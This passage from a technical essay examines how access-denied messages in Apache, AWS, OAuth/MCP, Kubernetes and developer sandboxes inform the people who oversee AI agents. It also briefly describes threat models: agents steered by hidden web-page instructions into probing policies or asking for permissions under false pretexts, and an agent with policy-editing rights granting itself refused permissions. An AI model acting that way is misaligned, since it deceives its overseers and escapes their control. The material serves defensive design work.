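Someone overseeing an agent won't read a Multiview report for every blocked request. The settings and the full list of side effects could go behind a link. The rule responsible and two or three fixes would fit in the message itself, each with its main side effect beside it, where it is harder to overlook than in a separate analysis. For Alice, an invented version might read:

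```
Apache refused Alice's request to read /Application/2021/.
Rule: only the group staff can open /Application/.
You can keep blocking the request, or:
1. Let Alice open the 2021 folder. This opens nothing else.
2. Let all volunteers open /Application/. This also gives
   them every other year's applications.
3. Add Alice to staff. This also gives her every other
   year's applications and the financial records.
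```

Shen and colleagues tested only the full report, so whether a message this short would prevent as many mistakes is a guess.

A sandbox has an advantage here because the side effects of its usual fixes are largely known in advance. A harness could list them without replaying any requests. For example, it could print that allowing registry.npmjs.org opens one host, while rerunning `npm install` outside the sandbox lifts all of the sandbox's limits.

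Who chooses from the list also matters. *AC4A* (2026) describes a permission system for agents that can handle a denial in several ways. In one mode, the agent asks the user for access and, if it can, passes on exactly what the system refused so the user can decide what to grant. In another, a language model picks and applies the permissions, and the agent retries until the action goes through. The paper warns that an attacker could manipulate this model with instructions hidden in what it reads. Even without an attacker, a successful retry shows only that the grant was broad enough, and adding Alice to staff would also make the retry succeed.

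## Amazon's access-denied messages and how much they reveal

The people in Shen and colleagues' experiments were there to fix the servers, so showing them everything about a refusal did no harm. A cloud service also has to refuse strangers, attackers and employees with narrow permissions. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out storage, servers and databases, has added detail to its access-denied messages in several steps since 2021, and it limits who sees the newest detail. AWS says the detail speeds up troubleshooting, but its announcements include no measurements. This section's evidence comes from documentation, simulations and outsiders' tests of the messages, none of which measures what people decide.

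### Explicit and implicit denials

AWS customers control access with policies, which are lists of statements that allow or deny actions. Several kinds of policy can apply to one request. An identity-based policy covers what a user or role can do. A role is a set of permissions that a person or program takes on temporarily. A resource-based policy covers who can use a resource, such as a bucket, which holds files in S3, Amazon's storage service. A company with many accounts can also write a service control policy, which caps what users in those accounts can do.

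AWS combines them roughly as follows:

1. If any applicable policy has a Deny statement for the action, AWS refuses the request, whatever the other policies allow. AWS's *The difference between explicit and implicit denies* calls this an explicit deny.
2. Without a Deny, the request still needs an Allow. Within one account, an Allow in either the identity-based or the resource-based policy is normally enough. If the user and the resource belong to different accounts, both policies must allow the action.
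3. Any policy that sets a cap, such as a service control policy, must allow the action too.
4. If a necessary Allow is missing, AWS refuses the request. This is an implicit denial.

An administrator can fix an implicit denial by adding an Allow, but must change the Deny to fix an explicit one, because no Allow can override it. (Codex's "blocked-by-allowlist" and "blocked-by-denylist" headers make a similar distinction.) An administrator who mistakes an explicit denial for an implicit one may add a broad Allow and then a broader one without clearing the error, whereas GRANT ALL did give the PostgreSQL user access. The extra Allows stay in force for everything else they cover until somebody removes them.

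Different people often have to make the two fixes. In an example from AWS (2021), a service control policy stops a developer from looking up a resource in SageMaker, Amazon's machine-learning service. The central security team manages that policy, so she sends them the access-denied message in a support ticket. If her role had only lacked an Allow, whoever manages permissions in her account could have added it.

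Sometimes no policy should change after a denial. AWS's *Policy evaluation for requests within a single account* describes a user named Carlos who tries to save a file to a bucket meant for logs. His identity-based policy forbids this. He had chosen the wrong bucket, so the fix is to use the right one.

### From "Access Denied" to the policy's identifier

Some of AWS's older messages did not even identify who made the request. AWS's *How can I troubleshoot access denied or unauthorized operation errors*, last updated in November 2020, explains how to find the requester when the error omits it. In September 2021 AWS began adding the type of policy responsible for the denial. AWS advised customers whose software matched the exact wording of the old messages to rely on error codes instead. This is also good advice for a harness that searches a program's output for denials.

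According to AWS's *Amazon S3 adds additional context to HTTP 403 Access Denied error messages* (2024), S3 followed in August 2024 by adding the user, the type of policy and the reason to its access-denied messages, but only for requests within one account. AWS's *Amazon S3 extends additional context for HTTP 403 Access Denied error messages* (2025) announced the same detail for requests within an organization, a group of accounts that a company manages together.

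On January 21, 2026, AWS (2026) announced the latest addition to its access-denied messages, the policy's Amazon Resource Name (ARN), which identifies the policy. S3 began including the ARN on August 13, according to *I Checked the Conditions Under Which the Policy ARN Is Displayed* (2026), a set of tests by the Japanese cloud consultancy Classmethod.

The table below splits one message from those tests into its parts. Classmethod had written a service control policy that forbade reading files in one bucket. It replaced the real names and numbers in the message with examples before publishing. The left column contains the whole message, read from top to bottom.

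| Text | Part of the denial | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `An error occurred (AccessDenied) when calling the GetObject operation:` | Error code and request | The program tried to fetch a file |
| `User: arn:aws:sts::123456789012:assumed-role/ExampleRole/ExampleSession` | Subject | A temporary session using ExampleRole, in account 123456789012 |
| `is not authorized to perform: s3:GetObject` | Operation | Reading a file in S3 |
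| `on resource: "arn:aws:s3:::amzn-s3-demo-bucket-scp/test.txt"` | Target | One file in one bucket |
| `with an explicit deny in a service control policy:` | Missing authority | A Deny in a policy that applies across accounts, so a new Allow won't help |
| `arn:aws:organizations::111122223333:policy/o-exampleorgid/service_control_policy/p-examplescpid` | Missing authority | The policy with the Deny, which belongs to account 111122223333 |

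The two account numbers differ because the policy belongs to the organization's management account. An administrator of the user's own account can't change the policy, and can see that from the message before trying.

ExampleSession is a name chosen when the session began. An agent that uses a developer's session will appear in denials under the developer's name. Giving the agent its own session, with a recognizable name, is an easy way to keep the subject of the denial accurate.

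The message omits the statement that matched and any conditions attached to it. For instance, if a policy denies an action only from outside the company's network, the developer could fix the problem by connecting to that network, but the message wouldn't show this. When several types of policy deny the same request, the message names only one. A security team might remove one Deny and then find that the retry fails because of another. If the second policy stays as it is, the first change has widened access without allowing the original request.

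No single policy causes an implicit denial, so the message ends with a phrase such as "because no resource-based policy allows the s3:GetObject action". Several examples of implicit denials in AWS's *Troubleshoot access denied error messages* also omit the resource the user tried to access. In one, the message tells a user that they can't read a secret, such as a stored password, but not which secret. Some people would probably respond by allowing access to every secret, just as they would probably grant every privilege when PostgreSQL's message doesn't name the missing one. The message for the implicit denial that Classmethod triggered in S3 did name the file.

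AWS's instructions can also lead people to grant too much access. For an explicit denial, the general guide recommends removing the Deny statement, which lifts the ban for everyone it covered. AWS's *Troubleshoot access denied (403 Forbidden) errors in Amazon S3* gives better advice for most types of policy, which is to change the Deny statement so that it exempts the user who needs access.

### Who sees the identifier

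AWS's *Enhanced access denied error messages with policy ARNs* describes two limits on the new detail. The policy's identifier appears only when the request comes from the same account or organization as the policy, to limit how far the information spreads. The message adds only the identifier, so a reader still needs permission to open the policy. AWS also stresses that it has not changed how it decides whether to allow or refuse requests.

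Only explicit denials include an identifier, and only for some types of policy:

| Type of policy | What it controls | Identifier in an explicit denial |
|---|---|---|
| Identity-based policy | What a user or role can do | Yes, unless inline |
| Session policy | The most that one temporary session can do | Yes, unless inline |
| Permissions boundary | The most that a user or role can do | Yes |
| Service control policy | The most that users in an organization's accounts can do | Yes |
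| Resource control policy | Access to an organization's resources, including by outsiders | Yes |
| Resource-based policy | Who can use a resource | No |
| VPC endpoint policy | Requests through a private network connection | No |
| Role trust policy | Who can take on a role | No |

An inline policy is one that the customer writes directly into a role or session, so it has no identifier for a denial message to include. Classmethod discovered this exception through testing and found no mention of it in the AWS guides it checked. Classmethod recommends keeping Deny statements in separately saved policies. Messages also vary by service. AWS is still gradually adding identifiers, some services don't use the standard format, and S3 returns a generic refusal for one kind of bucket.

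Classmethod also checked whether outsiders could see an identifier. It put two files in a public bucket and used a resource control policy to forbid reading one of them. An anonymous request for that file got only "Access Denied", while a signed-in user from the same organization got the full message, including the identifier. Classmethod did not test signed-in users from other organizations, but according to the S3 guide, they also get the generic message.

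Elsewhere in AWS, outsiders get more. Grzelak (2026), in *Don’t expose yourself in public*, reports that in services other than S3 the type of policy reaches callers from unrelated accounts, who can use it to work out which resources are open to the public. (Grzelak dates the policy types to January 2026, but AWS announced them in 2021, and the addition in January 2026 was the identifier.)

### What a refusal gives away

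Most of a detailed denial repeats what the caller already knows: its own identity, the operation it requested and the target. The new details are that the target exists and what controls access to it. These help a legitimate user get the problem fixed, but also help an attacker choose what to try next.

An agent following hostile instructions is in much the same position as an attacker with a stolen account. Instructions on a malicious web page could direct it to try many operations and report which policies block them. They could also have it ask its overseer for exactly the permission it lacks and give a plausible reason.

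Login pages are the most familiar example of deliberate vagueness. MOVEit Transfer, a file-transfer product, shows the same error for every failed login to stop attackers from learning which usernames exist, according to Progress' help page *Access Denied*. The page lists seven common causes, including a wrong password, expired access and a missing security certificate. Someone whose temporary access has expired can't tell from the error whether they just mistyped their password. If they keep trying, the system may suspend the account for too many failed attempts, and the error will still be the same.

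Some services also hide whether a resource exists. The HTTP standard lets a server do this by answering 404 "Not Found" instead of 403 "Forbidden", and GitHub does so for private repositories. S3 doesn't hide whether a bucket exists. In Classmethod's tests, an anonymous request got a 403 for a private bucket and a 404 for a nonexistent one.

For the person overseeing an agent, "not found" is worse than a vague refusal because it doesn't look like a refusal. An agent that gets a 404 for a private repository may report that the address is wrong, so the person never considers granting access. *Access control design* (2024), a blog post, describes the same problem among people. A workplace installed a file system that hid every folder a user couldn't open. Colleagues kept mentioning files that others couldn't see, and some people learned much later that they had never received all the folders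 they requested.

### Know: feedback with its own disclosure policy

*Know Why Your Access Was Denied* (Kapadia and Sampemane, 2004) proposed a compromise between explaining a denial in full and not explaining it at all. Its framework, Know, works out how a refused user could get access and uses a second policy, the meta-policy, to decide what that user may learn. *Models for Privacy in Ubiquitous Computing Environments* (Kapadia, 2005) explains that administrators can tailor the feedback to individual users according to the threat they see to the policy's contents.

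Know represents the access policy as an ordered binary decision diagram, a chart of yes-or-no questions asked in a fixed order and ending in "allow" or "deny". A refused request has followed a path to "deny". Any path to "allow" is a possible explanation because it shows which answers would have to change, and cost functions help select useful explanations.

In an invented example, a company lets finance staff open a payroll file during office hours. Outside those hours they need an audit pass. Priya, who works in finance, tries to open the file at 20:00 without a pass:

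```
In finance?
  no  -> deny
  yes -> Between 9:00 and 17:00?
           yes -> allow
           no  -> Audit pass?
                    yes -> allow
                    no  -> deny    (Priya's request)
```

Suppose waiting until morning has a score of 10 and getting a pass has a score of 5, where lower is better. The explanation with the better score is that Priya needs an audit pass. But the company doesn't want its staff to know that an audit is under way, so the meta-policy hides that question from her. She gets a message that she can open the file between 9:00 and 17:00. An administrator who looks up the same refusal sees both routes.

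More generally, let S be a set of facts to change and c(a) the penalty for changing fact a. The software looks for the S that leads to "allow", contains nothing hidden from the reader, and has the smallest total penalty, Σ c(a) over all a in S. *EXTree* (Chowdary and Sural, 2026) describes a newer system that does this by giving an infinite penalty to any explanation with a hidden condition.

Chowdary and Sural also measured how much a system can hide before it can no longer give useful feedback. On one set of simulated policies, their software found an explanation for every refusal when 80% of the conditions were visible, for 53% of refusals when half were visible, and for none when 30% or less were visible. The explanations it found also became harder to act on, with their average difficulty score rising from 187 with everything visible to 301 with half visible, because hiding conditions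 had removed easier options. The thresholds would differ for real policies, where administrators choose what to hide instead of hiding a set fraction.

These costs measure the effort of a change, not what else it would open up, so a low-cost change may not be safe. In *EXTree*'s example, a policy refuses a human resources manager with medium clearance. One suggested fix is to move the manager to finance, at a cost of 50. That could give the manager access to everything the finance department can read, much as adding Alice to staff would have opened the financial records. It also wouldn't work under the three rules the paper prints, because none of them admits a finance manager with medium clearance. The other suggestion, changing the clearance to low at a cost of 70, does satisfy a rule. Software that suggests fixes should test each one against the policy before showing it.

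Hiding a condition doesn't always keep it secret, either. If most refusals include a suggestion, a user who gets a refusal without one can guess that a hidden condition is involved.

### A short message for the agent and a fuller one for the person

AWS already has a version of this for some operations. It returns an encoded message with the refusal, and only people with a particular permission can decode it. AWS's *DecodeAuthorizationMessage* explains that the message is encoded because the details can include privileged information that the requester should not see. In the guide's sample, the decoded message shows that a user named Bob tried to stop a particular server, that no policy explicitly denied the request, and which labels the server carried.

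A harness could split its denials in the same way. This invented pair reports the refusal from Classmethod's test:

```
To the agent:
Access denied: s3:GetObject on amzn-s3-demo-bucket-scp/test.txt.
Retrying will not help. Reference: 4821.

To the person:
Reference: 4821
The agent's session ExampleSession tried to read test.txt in
amzn-s3-demo-bucket-scp.
A service control policy (p-examplescpid) explicitly denies this.
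Only the central security team can change that policy.
```

The agent's version repeats only what the agent sent, apart from the advice not to retry. But it confirms a refusal, so it would not be suitable where even the file's existence is secret.

The split works only if the agent and the person have different permissions. An agent that uses a developer's credentials can decode whatever the developer can. People may also undo the split by pasting the full message into the chat and asking the agent for help.

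The fuller message also has to reach the person reliably. AWS's encoded text can be up to 10,240 characters long, a stray line break makes it invalid, and it eventually expires. An agent that summarizes its errors would almost certainly lose it, so the harness should send it to the person directly. CloudTrail, AWS's record of account activity, also keeps the complete S3 message, but only if the customer has already turned on a paid option that records access to individual files. AWS also offers administrators an automated report that starts from CloudTrail's records, lists the policies responsible for a refusal and suggests fixes.

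The agent can't tell from the short message above whether a permission is missing or the action is banned, so it can't explain the problem to the person or judge whether a similar request would succeed. It may give up on a task that it could have finished another way, or waste time on alternatives that the same policy forbids.

Withholding details from a denial message is also a weak substitute for limiting what the agent can change. Classmethod describes IAM Policy Autopilot, a tool that reads an AWS denial message, identifies the missing permission and can add it. Agents can call the tool through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to other software. An agent whose credentials let it edit policies could therefore grant itself the permission it was refused, without anyone's approval. A less detailed message might slow this down, but removing the agent's permission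 to edit policies would prevent it.

On a developer's own computer, a split message is probably not worth the trouble. The list of allowed hosts is rarely confidential, and an agent can usually find out whether a host is on it by trying to connect. A split message is more useful in a company's cloud, where the name of a policy or the existence of a customer's files may be confidential.

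## Missing scopes in OAuth and the Model Context Protocol

AWS describes the missing permission in a sentence that a person has to read and act on. OAuth, a standard that lets people give a program limited access to their accounts without sharing a password, puts it in a labelled field, so software can read it and request the permission itself. The standards, manuals and bug reports on this mechanism document what reaches the person, but they don't measure what people decide.

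Under OAuth, a program sends an access token with each request. The token is a string that represents the scopes a user has granted, which are named permissions such as `files:read`. An authorization server shows the user a consent screen and issues the token if the user agrees. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) can use OAuth for tools that agents reach over the web.

### From a refused call to a consent screen

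Suppose the agent working on the online shop finds a bug it can't fix and tries to report it as an issue in the shop's GitHub repository, acme/shop. GitHub runs an MCP server with a tool for this, create_issue. In January, GitHub (2026) announced that users who connect through OAuth get requests for missing scopes on demand. The exchange works as follows under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the current specification, dated July 28:

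1. The agent calls create_issue. The harness, acting as the MCP client, sends the call with the developer's token.
2. The server finds that the token lacks a scope. It answers 403 with the error "insufficient_scope" and the scopes that the call needs.
3. The client adds these to the scopes it has requested before and opens the authorization server's page in a browser.
4. The developer reads the consent screen and agrees or refuses.
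5. If the developer agrees, the client gets a new token and retries the call. If the call keeps failing, the client should give up after a few attempts.

A missing or expired token should produce a 401 instead, which prompts the client to log in. GitHub's *Intelligent Scope Features* (2026) describes a 401 for missing scopes too, so a client that follows the specification strictly might treat a missing scope as a failed login.

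Step 3 changed in 2026. The November 2025 revision introduced on-demand consent (Model Context Protocol, 2025), but it did not specify whether clients should keep their old scopes. WunderGraph's *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization* describes an infinite loop that resulted. The server named only the scopes needed for the current operation, and the client requested only those. A client that replaces its read scope with a write scope is refused the next time it tries to read, switches back, and then can't write. The July revision has the client request both its old scopes and the new ones.

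The union stops the loop, but it also means the client's access tends to grow and never shrink. In an example from WorkOS, a company that sells login software, an agent deletes a production database using a scope that the user granted three hours earlier. The token is valid and the scope is sufficient, so the request is not refused and nobody gets a message.

The specification is also inconsistent about whether the client should add the scopes "previously granted" or those "previously requested". GitHub lets users grant less access than an app requests, so a client following the second wording would ask again for a scope that the user had deliberately removed.

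### What the response has to contain

*The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (RFC 6750; Jones and Hardt, 2012) defined the error that MCP uses. The table below breaks down the MCP specification's example, in which a client tried to write a file. "Recommended" stands for SHOULD in these documents, which lets an implementer depart from a rule for a good reason.

| Text in the response | Meaning | RFC 6750 | MCP |
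|---|---|---|---|
| `HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden` | The server refused the request | Recommended | Required in one passage, recommended in another |
| `WWW-Authenticate: Bearer` | The refusal concerns the access token | Required | Recommended |
| `error="insufficient_scope"` | The token doesn't carry enough permission | Recommended | Recommended |
| `scope="files:write"` | The missing authority | Optional | Recommended |
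| `resource_metadata="..."` | Where to find the server's authorization details | Not included | Recommended |
| `error_description="File write permission required for this operation"` | An explanation in words | Optional | Optional |

Neither document requires a server to name the missing scope, and MCP makes authorization optional. MCP recommends against using its authorization mechanism for programs that run on the developer's own computer and exchange messages directly with the harness. If a server names scopes, the client must treat them as authoritative for the current operation. The server should list all the scopes the operation needs at once, so that the person doesn't face one consent screen after another.

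Leaving out the scope can lead to a client being granted too much access before anyone sees a message. Under MCP, if the server's 401 response doesn't name a scope when a client first connects, the client should request every scope on the server's published list. The administrators who granted ALL because PostgreSQL hadn't named the privilege did much the same thing, but here the software does it. The published list is meant to cover only basic functions, so the harm depends on whether the server's developers kept it short.

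The error code can also give the wrong cause. A developer, edouardhue, reported that the Java library Spring Security returned an "insufficient scope" error even when something else had caused the refusal. A person who trusts this message may add scopes to the token and still get the same error.

Even a complete response omits the subject, identifies the server but not the file, and includes the operation only in the optional description. The client can fill in most of the missing details because it sent the call and still has the tool's name and arguments.

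### A scope that covers every repository

GitHub's documentation for create_issue lists one required scope, `repo`. According to GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps*, `repo` grants full access to public and private repositories, including permission to change their code. It also covers some resources owned by organizations, such as team memberships and projects. A response with `scope="repo"` would be accurate, but a developer who followed it would grant far more access than the agent needed for the refused operation, which was to file one issue in one repository.

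In the PostgreSQL experiment, administrators who learned which privilege was missing could grant exactly that privilege. For create_issue, there is no narrower scope to grant. GitHub has a scope limited to public repositories, but the documentation doesn't list it among those that create_issue accepts. Code Climate's *Setting GitHub OAuth Permission Levels*, a help page for a code-analysis service, tells customers that the service will never write to their code but has to request write access because GitHub has no read-only version of the scope. Rewording the denial message can't fix this, since a message can only name permissions that exist.

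If a server checks scopes before a tool runs, a refused call leaves nothing half finished, unlike the interrupted npm installation. *OAuth scope challenge support (step-up auth)* (SamMorrowDrums, 2026) proposes adding such a check to MCP's server software. But developers would declare the scopes once for each tool, so create_issue would produce the same refusal whichever repository the agent named. The MCP specification allows a server to work out the scopes from a call's arguments, though this would help only if the service had different scopes for different repositories.

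The broad grant may not work. GitHub's scopes limit what an app can do with the user's access and never add to it, so consenting to `repo` doesn't help if the developer's own account can't open acme/shop. An organization's administrators can also block an app. In both cases the retry fails, but the token keeps its new scope. McGuinness's *Least Privilege MCP Tool Calls* distinguishes the user's consent from a reviewer's approval and from a request for access. A scope error leads the client only to seek the user's consent, even when someone else controls the resource.

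GitHub offers narrower permissions through fine-grained personal access tokens, which a developer creates by hand and whose permissions depend on the repository. But GitHub's *PAT Scope Filtering* explains that these tokens don't use OAuth scopes, so the agent gets an ordinary error when a call fails. The developer therefore has to choose between a refusal that software can act on and a permission that roughly fits the task.

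An agent using one of GitHub's older "classic" tokens may not receive a refusal. When the server starts, it checks the token's scopes and hides most tools that the token can't use. An agent without create_issue in its list will probably report that it can't file issues, and the developer may never learn that a missing scope was the reason.

### Requests that include the action and target

Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, the standard known as RFC 9396, let a client describe the access it wants in a structured form instead of a single word. GitHub's scopes don't work this way, but an invented request for the shop's issue might look like this:

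```
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "repository_access",
  "actions": ["create_issue"],
  "identifier": "acme/shop"
}]
```

The type determines how the authorization server interprets the other fields, and each service defines its own types. The actions field holds the operation and the identifier holds the target. If the developer agreed, the token would allow that action in that repository and nothing else.

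Clients can still ask for too much by accident, because an object requests every combination of its values. An object with |A| actions, |L| locations and |D| kinds of data requests |A| × |L| × |D| permissions. For example, an object that lists two actions (read and write), one location and two kinds of data (contacts and photos) requests 2 × 1 × 2 = 4 permissions. A client that only needs to read contacts and write photos has to send two objects, each requesting one permission.

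RFC 9396 covers what a client can ask for, but it gives the server that refused the call no way to state which authorization details were missing. Dmitry (2025), in *RAR's equivalent of insufficient_scope*, raised this on the OAuth working group's mailing list and sketched a new error. Zehavi (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Remediation*, a draft that the working group published in August, defines an error for this case called "insufficient_authorization". The server builds the required details from the failed request and returns them, and the client can pass them directly to the authorization server without interpreting them. In one example, the details specify a payment of 100 euros to one bank account.

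The draft also provides for tokens that work only once, which could give the person a true "allow once" option. To prevent loops, a client must stop if the server rejects a newly issued token for the same reason. (Zehavi also advises servers to leave sensitive data out of the details, for much the same reasons that AWS limits its messages.)

The server encodes these details as a string of letters and digits, so people could not read them in the raw response. The readable description in both of Zehavi's examples is just "Additional authorization is required". A harness that showed only this description would leave out the details that make the denial precise.

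MCP has not adopted this error, but the charter for its authorization group lists structured denials and Rich Authorization Requests among the group's topics. The OpenID Foundation's *COAZ* (2026), another draft, would check every tool call against the agent's identity, the user's identity and the specific resource, which OAuth alone doesn't do.

Kubernetes, a system for running software across many servers, already names the target in its refusals. If an account called deploy-agent tries to read a stored database password without permission, the message looks like this:

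```
secrets "db-password" is forbidden: User "deploy-agent" cannot get
resource "secrets" in API group "" in the namespace "shop"
```

The subject is deploy-agent, and the operation, which Kubernetes calls a verb, is get. The target is the secret named db-password in the namespace shop, a named section of the system. (The empty API group stands for Kubernetes' core types of resource.) Kubernetes' role-based permissions contain only rules that allow things, so the missing authority is a rule that nobody has written. The message has what an administrator needs to write it:

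```
apiGroups: [""]
resources: ["secrets"]
resourceNames: ["db-password"]
verbs: ["get"]
```

It's still easy to grant too much. Without the resourceNames line, deploy-agent could read every secret in the namespace, and the original error would still go away. Some operations can't be limited this narrowly. For example, Kubernetes can't restrict the creation of an object by name, because the name may not be available when it checks the permission.

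The Kubernetes message is harder for software to parse than an OAuth scope. Kubernetes also returns a structured version of the refusal with the object's name and type, but the user and the verb appear only in the message text.

### What is left on the consent screen

Jones and Hardt specify that neither the scope value nor the error description is meant for end users. The authorization server writes the consent screen, and all it knows about the refusal is what the client passes on. In the create_issue example, the details thin out along the way:

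| Part | Agent's call | Server's refusal | Request for consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Create an issue | Only if the server adds a description | Missing |
| Target | acme/shop | The MCP server's address | The MCP server's address |
| Subject | The harness, using the developer's token | Missing | The harness, by its registered name |
| Missing authority | Not known yet | `repo` | `repo`, together with earlier scopes |

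GitHub's authorization form shows the developer which scopes an app requests, such as access to repositories, but the request doesn't include the reason. Because the client merges old and new scopes, the developer may not be able to tell which one the agent was just refused unless the authorization server marks it. The form would look the same if instructions hidden in a web page had led the agent to make the refused call.

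RFC 9396 would help here because it requires the authorization server to show the user everything the client has requested, which would include the repository. Whoever builds the screen decides how clearly it explains the request.

Sometimes the person never reaches a consent screen. In February, gurudatta-stripe (2026) reported in *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* that Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, showed an error when a tool call lacked a scope but offered no way to grant it. The server's response named the missing scope, `product_write`, but Cursor didn't display it. The user had to log out and go through the whole consent process again. Someone who replied on Cursor's forum had trouble finding any MCP server that used scopes like this, because the ones they knew gave the agent the same permissions as the user's account. If this one person's experience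 is typical, many agents connected through MCP never get a scope error because they already have all the user's access.

A harness could restore most of what gets lost by showing its own message before it opens the browser. An invented one for create_issue might read:

```
GitHub's server refused the agent's request to create an issue
in acme/shop.
Missing authority: the scope "repo".
Granting it would also let this app change the code in every
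repository you can write to. This tool accepts no narrower scope.
You can refuse and create the issue yourself.
```

The harness already has the facts for the first two sentences. The warning is harder to produce because each service defines its own scopes and no central registry explains them. The server's refusal doesn't explain them either, so the harness's developers would have to write an explanation for each service or find one in its documentation.

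## How sandboxes on a developer's computer report what they blocked

The developers of a web service such as GitHub write its refusal messages, so they can name the missing scope. When a sandbox on a developer's computer blocks a file operation, the program gets only an error number from the operating system, and the details are either written to a system log or not recorded. Several harnesses and sandboxing tools try to recover those details. This section relies on their manuals and source code, which contain no data on people's decisions.

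### One number per refusal

A program creates a file by making a system call, a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel checks the request against the ordinary file permissions and the sandbox's rules. It has the process, the operation and the path available during this check, but if it refuses the request, it returns only a number to the program. In the samples in Salaün's *Landlock* (2026), that number is 13 (EACCES) for a refused file write and 1 (EPERM) for a refused signal to another process.

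The program can include the path in its error message because it supplied the path, but it can't name the rule that blocked it. It also can't tell a sandbox's refusal from an ordinary one, since normal file permissions produce the same error numbers.

macOS has a built-in sandboxing system called Seatbelt. Linux has several mechanisms, which sandboxing tools combine:

| Mechanism | How it restricts a program | What the program usually gets | What it records |
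|---|---|---|---|
| Seatbelt | Checks operations against a profile of rules | "Operation not permitted" | Process, operation and target, in the system log |
| Landlock | Limits access to files and some network and signal operations | "Permission denied" for files | Missing right, target and process, in the audit log if auditing is on |
| seccomp filter | Blocks system calls by type and simple arguments | A code that the filter's author chose | Usually nothing |
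| seccomp with notifications | Passes chosen system calls to a supervising program | The supervisor's answer | Whatever the supervisor writes down |
| bubblewrap | Gives the program its own view of the file system, with some files missing or read-only | "No such file or directory" or "Read-only file system" | Nothing |

Bubblewrap hides forbidden files from a program instead of refusing requests for them, so it has no refusal to record. If the program tries to open a hidden file, the kernel reports that the file can't be found. According to vznjs' *src/exec/sandbox-runtime.ts*, documentation for a tool that runs project tasks, some programs catch this error and carry on, so nobody learns that the sandbox hid anything.

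Claude Code and Codex both use Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux (Plaskett, 2026, *An Introduction to AI Coding Agent Security*). According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex moved to bubblewrap in version 0.115 and adds seccomp by default. People who run these agents on Linux therefore don't normally get Landlock's records, the best that any of these mechanisms produces by itself. Grida's *Sandbox Runtime (srt)*, a guide to the open-source sandbox beneath Claude Code, notes that finding violations on Linux requires strace, which logs system calls, or an equivalent tool.

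### What Linux can report

In one of Salaün's samples, a shell tries to write to /etc/passwd, the list of the computer's accounts, from a sandbox that allows writing only in /tmp. The Landlock record includes this:

```
blockers=fs.write_file path="/etc/passwd"
```

The "blockers" field shows which right the sandbox had not granted, in this case the right to write to that file. Other records in the same event identify the process and the command that started it. If an operation lacks several rights, the field lists them all, so a person doesn't have to grant one to discover the next. When the sandbox closes, Landlock also logs the total number of requests it refused, including any it didn't log individually. A tool can compare that total with the records it has and warn the person if some are missing.

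These records are hard for a harness to use. Auditing has to be on, and reading the audit log normally requires administrator rights. By default, Landlock logs denials only for the program that set up the sandbox, so a harness that wraps `npm install` has to turn on logging for other programs started inside it, as Salaün's sample does for its shell.

A supervising program avoids the audit log altogether. *landstrip 0.17.24*, the manual for a sandbox aimed at coding agents, describes a supervisor that uses seccomp notifications to intercept attempts to open files. For each refusal, it writes a structured record with these fields:

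| Field | Value in the manual's example | Part of the denial |
|---|---|---|
| `operation` | `write` | Operation |
| `path` | `/repo/out` | Target |
| `process` | `/usr/bin/sh`, number 1234 | Subject |
| `reason` | `allow_miss` | Missing authority |
| `suggested_grant` | `allowWrite` for `/repo/out` | A fix for that path alone |

The reason is `allow_miss` when no rule allows the path and `deny_match` when a rule forbids it. Codex's network headers and AWS's messages make the same distinction. Landstrip also uses Landlock, which doesn't notify the supervisor when it refuses something, so those refusals produce no record.

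macOS has no counterpart to these notifications for Seatbelt, according to a comment in the source code of another sandbox, *nono 0.63.0*. Tools there have to search the system log.

### Codex's list of four denials

*add codex debug seatbelt --log-denials* (Rose, 2025) added an option to Codex that does this search. When a developer runs a command in Codex's macOS sandbox with the option on, Codex follows the system log and tracks every process the command starts so it can pick out their denials. It prints a list of those denials when the command finishes.

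Rose's sample command asks the shell, bash, to write the word "foo" to a new file in the user's home directory. Bash prints the file's path and "Operation not permitted". Codex then lists four denials, all from bash:

| Operation | Target | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `file-write-data` | `/dev/tty` | Write to the terminal |
| `file-write-data` | `/dev/ttys001` | Write to the same terminal under its other name |
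| `sysctl-read` | `kern.ngroups` | Read a kernel setting about user groups |
| `file-write-create` | `/Users/nornagon/foo.txt` | Create the file |

Only the last denial explains the failure. A developer who worked down the list would loosen the sandbox three times before reaching the rule that caused it. Even the last denial shows only that Seatbelt blocked bash from creating foo.txt, not which permission was missing. The developer has to work out that the home directory is outside the folders where Codex lets commands write.

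In this sample, it is easy to tell which denial caused the error, because bash's error contains the same path as the last denial. Some programs give less detail. When git can't sign a commit because the sandbox blocked something, its final line is "fatal: failed to write commit object", which matches no line in a list of denials.

The order of the denials is a weaker clue. In Salaün's sample, the shell is also refused access to /dev/tty before the write to /etc/passwd fails, so the decisive denial comes last in both examples. But each command does one thing and stops. An installation may continue after the decisive denial, trying other locations or deleting temporary files, and could trigger more denials.

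Rose calls the technique "best-effort" because the system log may drop entries and Codex can miss processes that exit very quickly. The sandbox may therefore have blocked something even when the list is empty.

OpenAI documents the option only for macOS, as part of a command for testing the sandbox by hand. As with PostgreSQL's debug messages, the person has to know the option exists and reproduce the failure. The second attempt may behave differently from the first, for example if `npm install` had already written half its files.

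### Whose denial is it?

The macOS log covers the whole computer, and other sandboxed programs, such as the Safari browser, produce denials all the time. A typical entry, from the tests in *nono-cli 0.64.1*, looks like this:

```
Sandbox: cat(1234) deny(1) file-read-data /Users/test/.ssh/id_rsa
```

Each denial entry contains the program's name, its process number, the operation and the file. Nono accepts an entry if the process number or the name matches the command it started. An earlier version accepted denials from any process, so it could attribute Safari's denials to the agent's command.

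The stricter rule can instead miss relevant denials. If npm starts a helper program with a different name and number, nono's filter discards the helper's denials. Codex would usually keep them because it follows every process that the command starts.

A short command such as `cat`, which prints a file, can finish before its denial appears in the live log. If nono has found no denial when the command ends, it searches the last ten seconds of the stored log, but only for file operations.

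The process name in the log may not help a person much. In a sample filter from Agent Safehouse's *Debugging Sandbox Denials*, the agent's process appears as "2.1.34", which looks like a version number. A harness can translate such names because it started the process.

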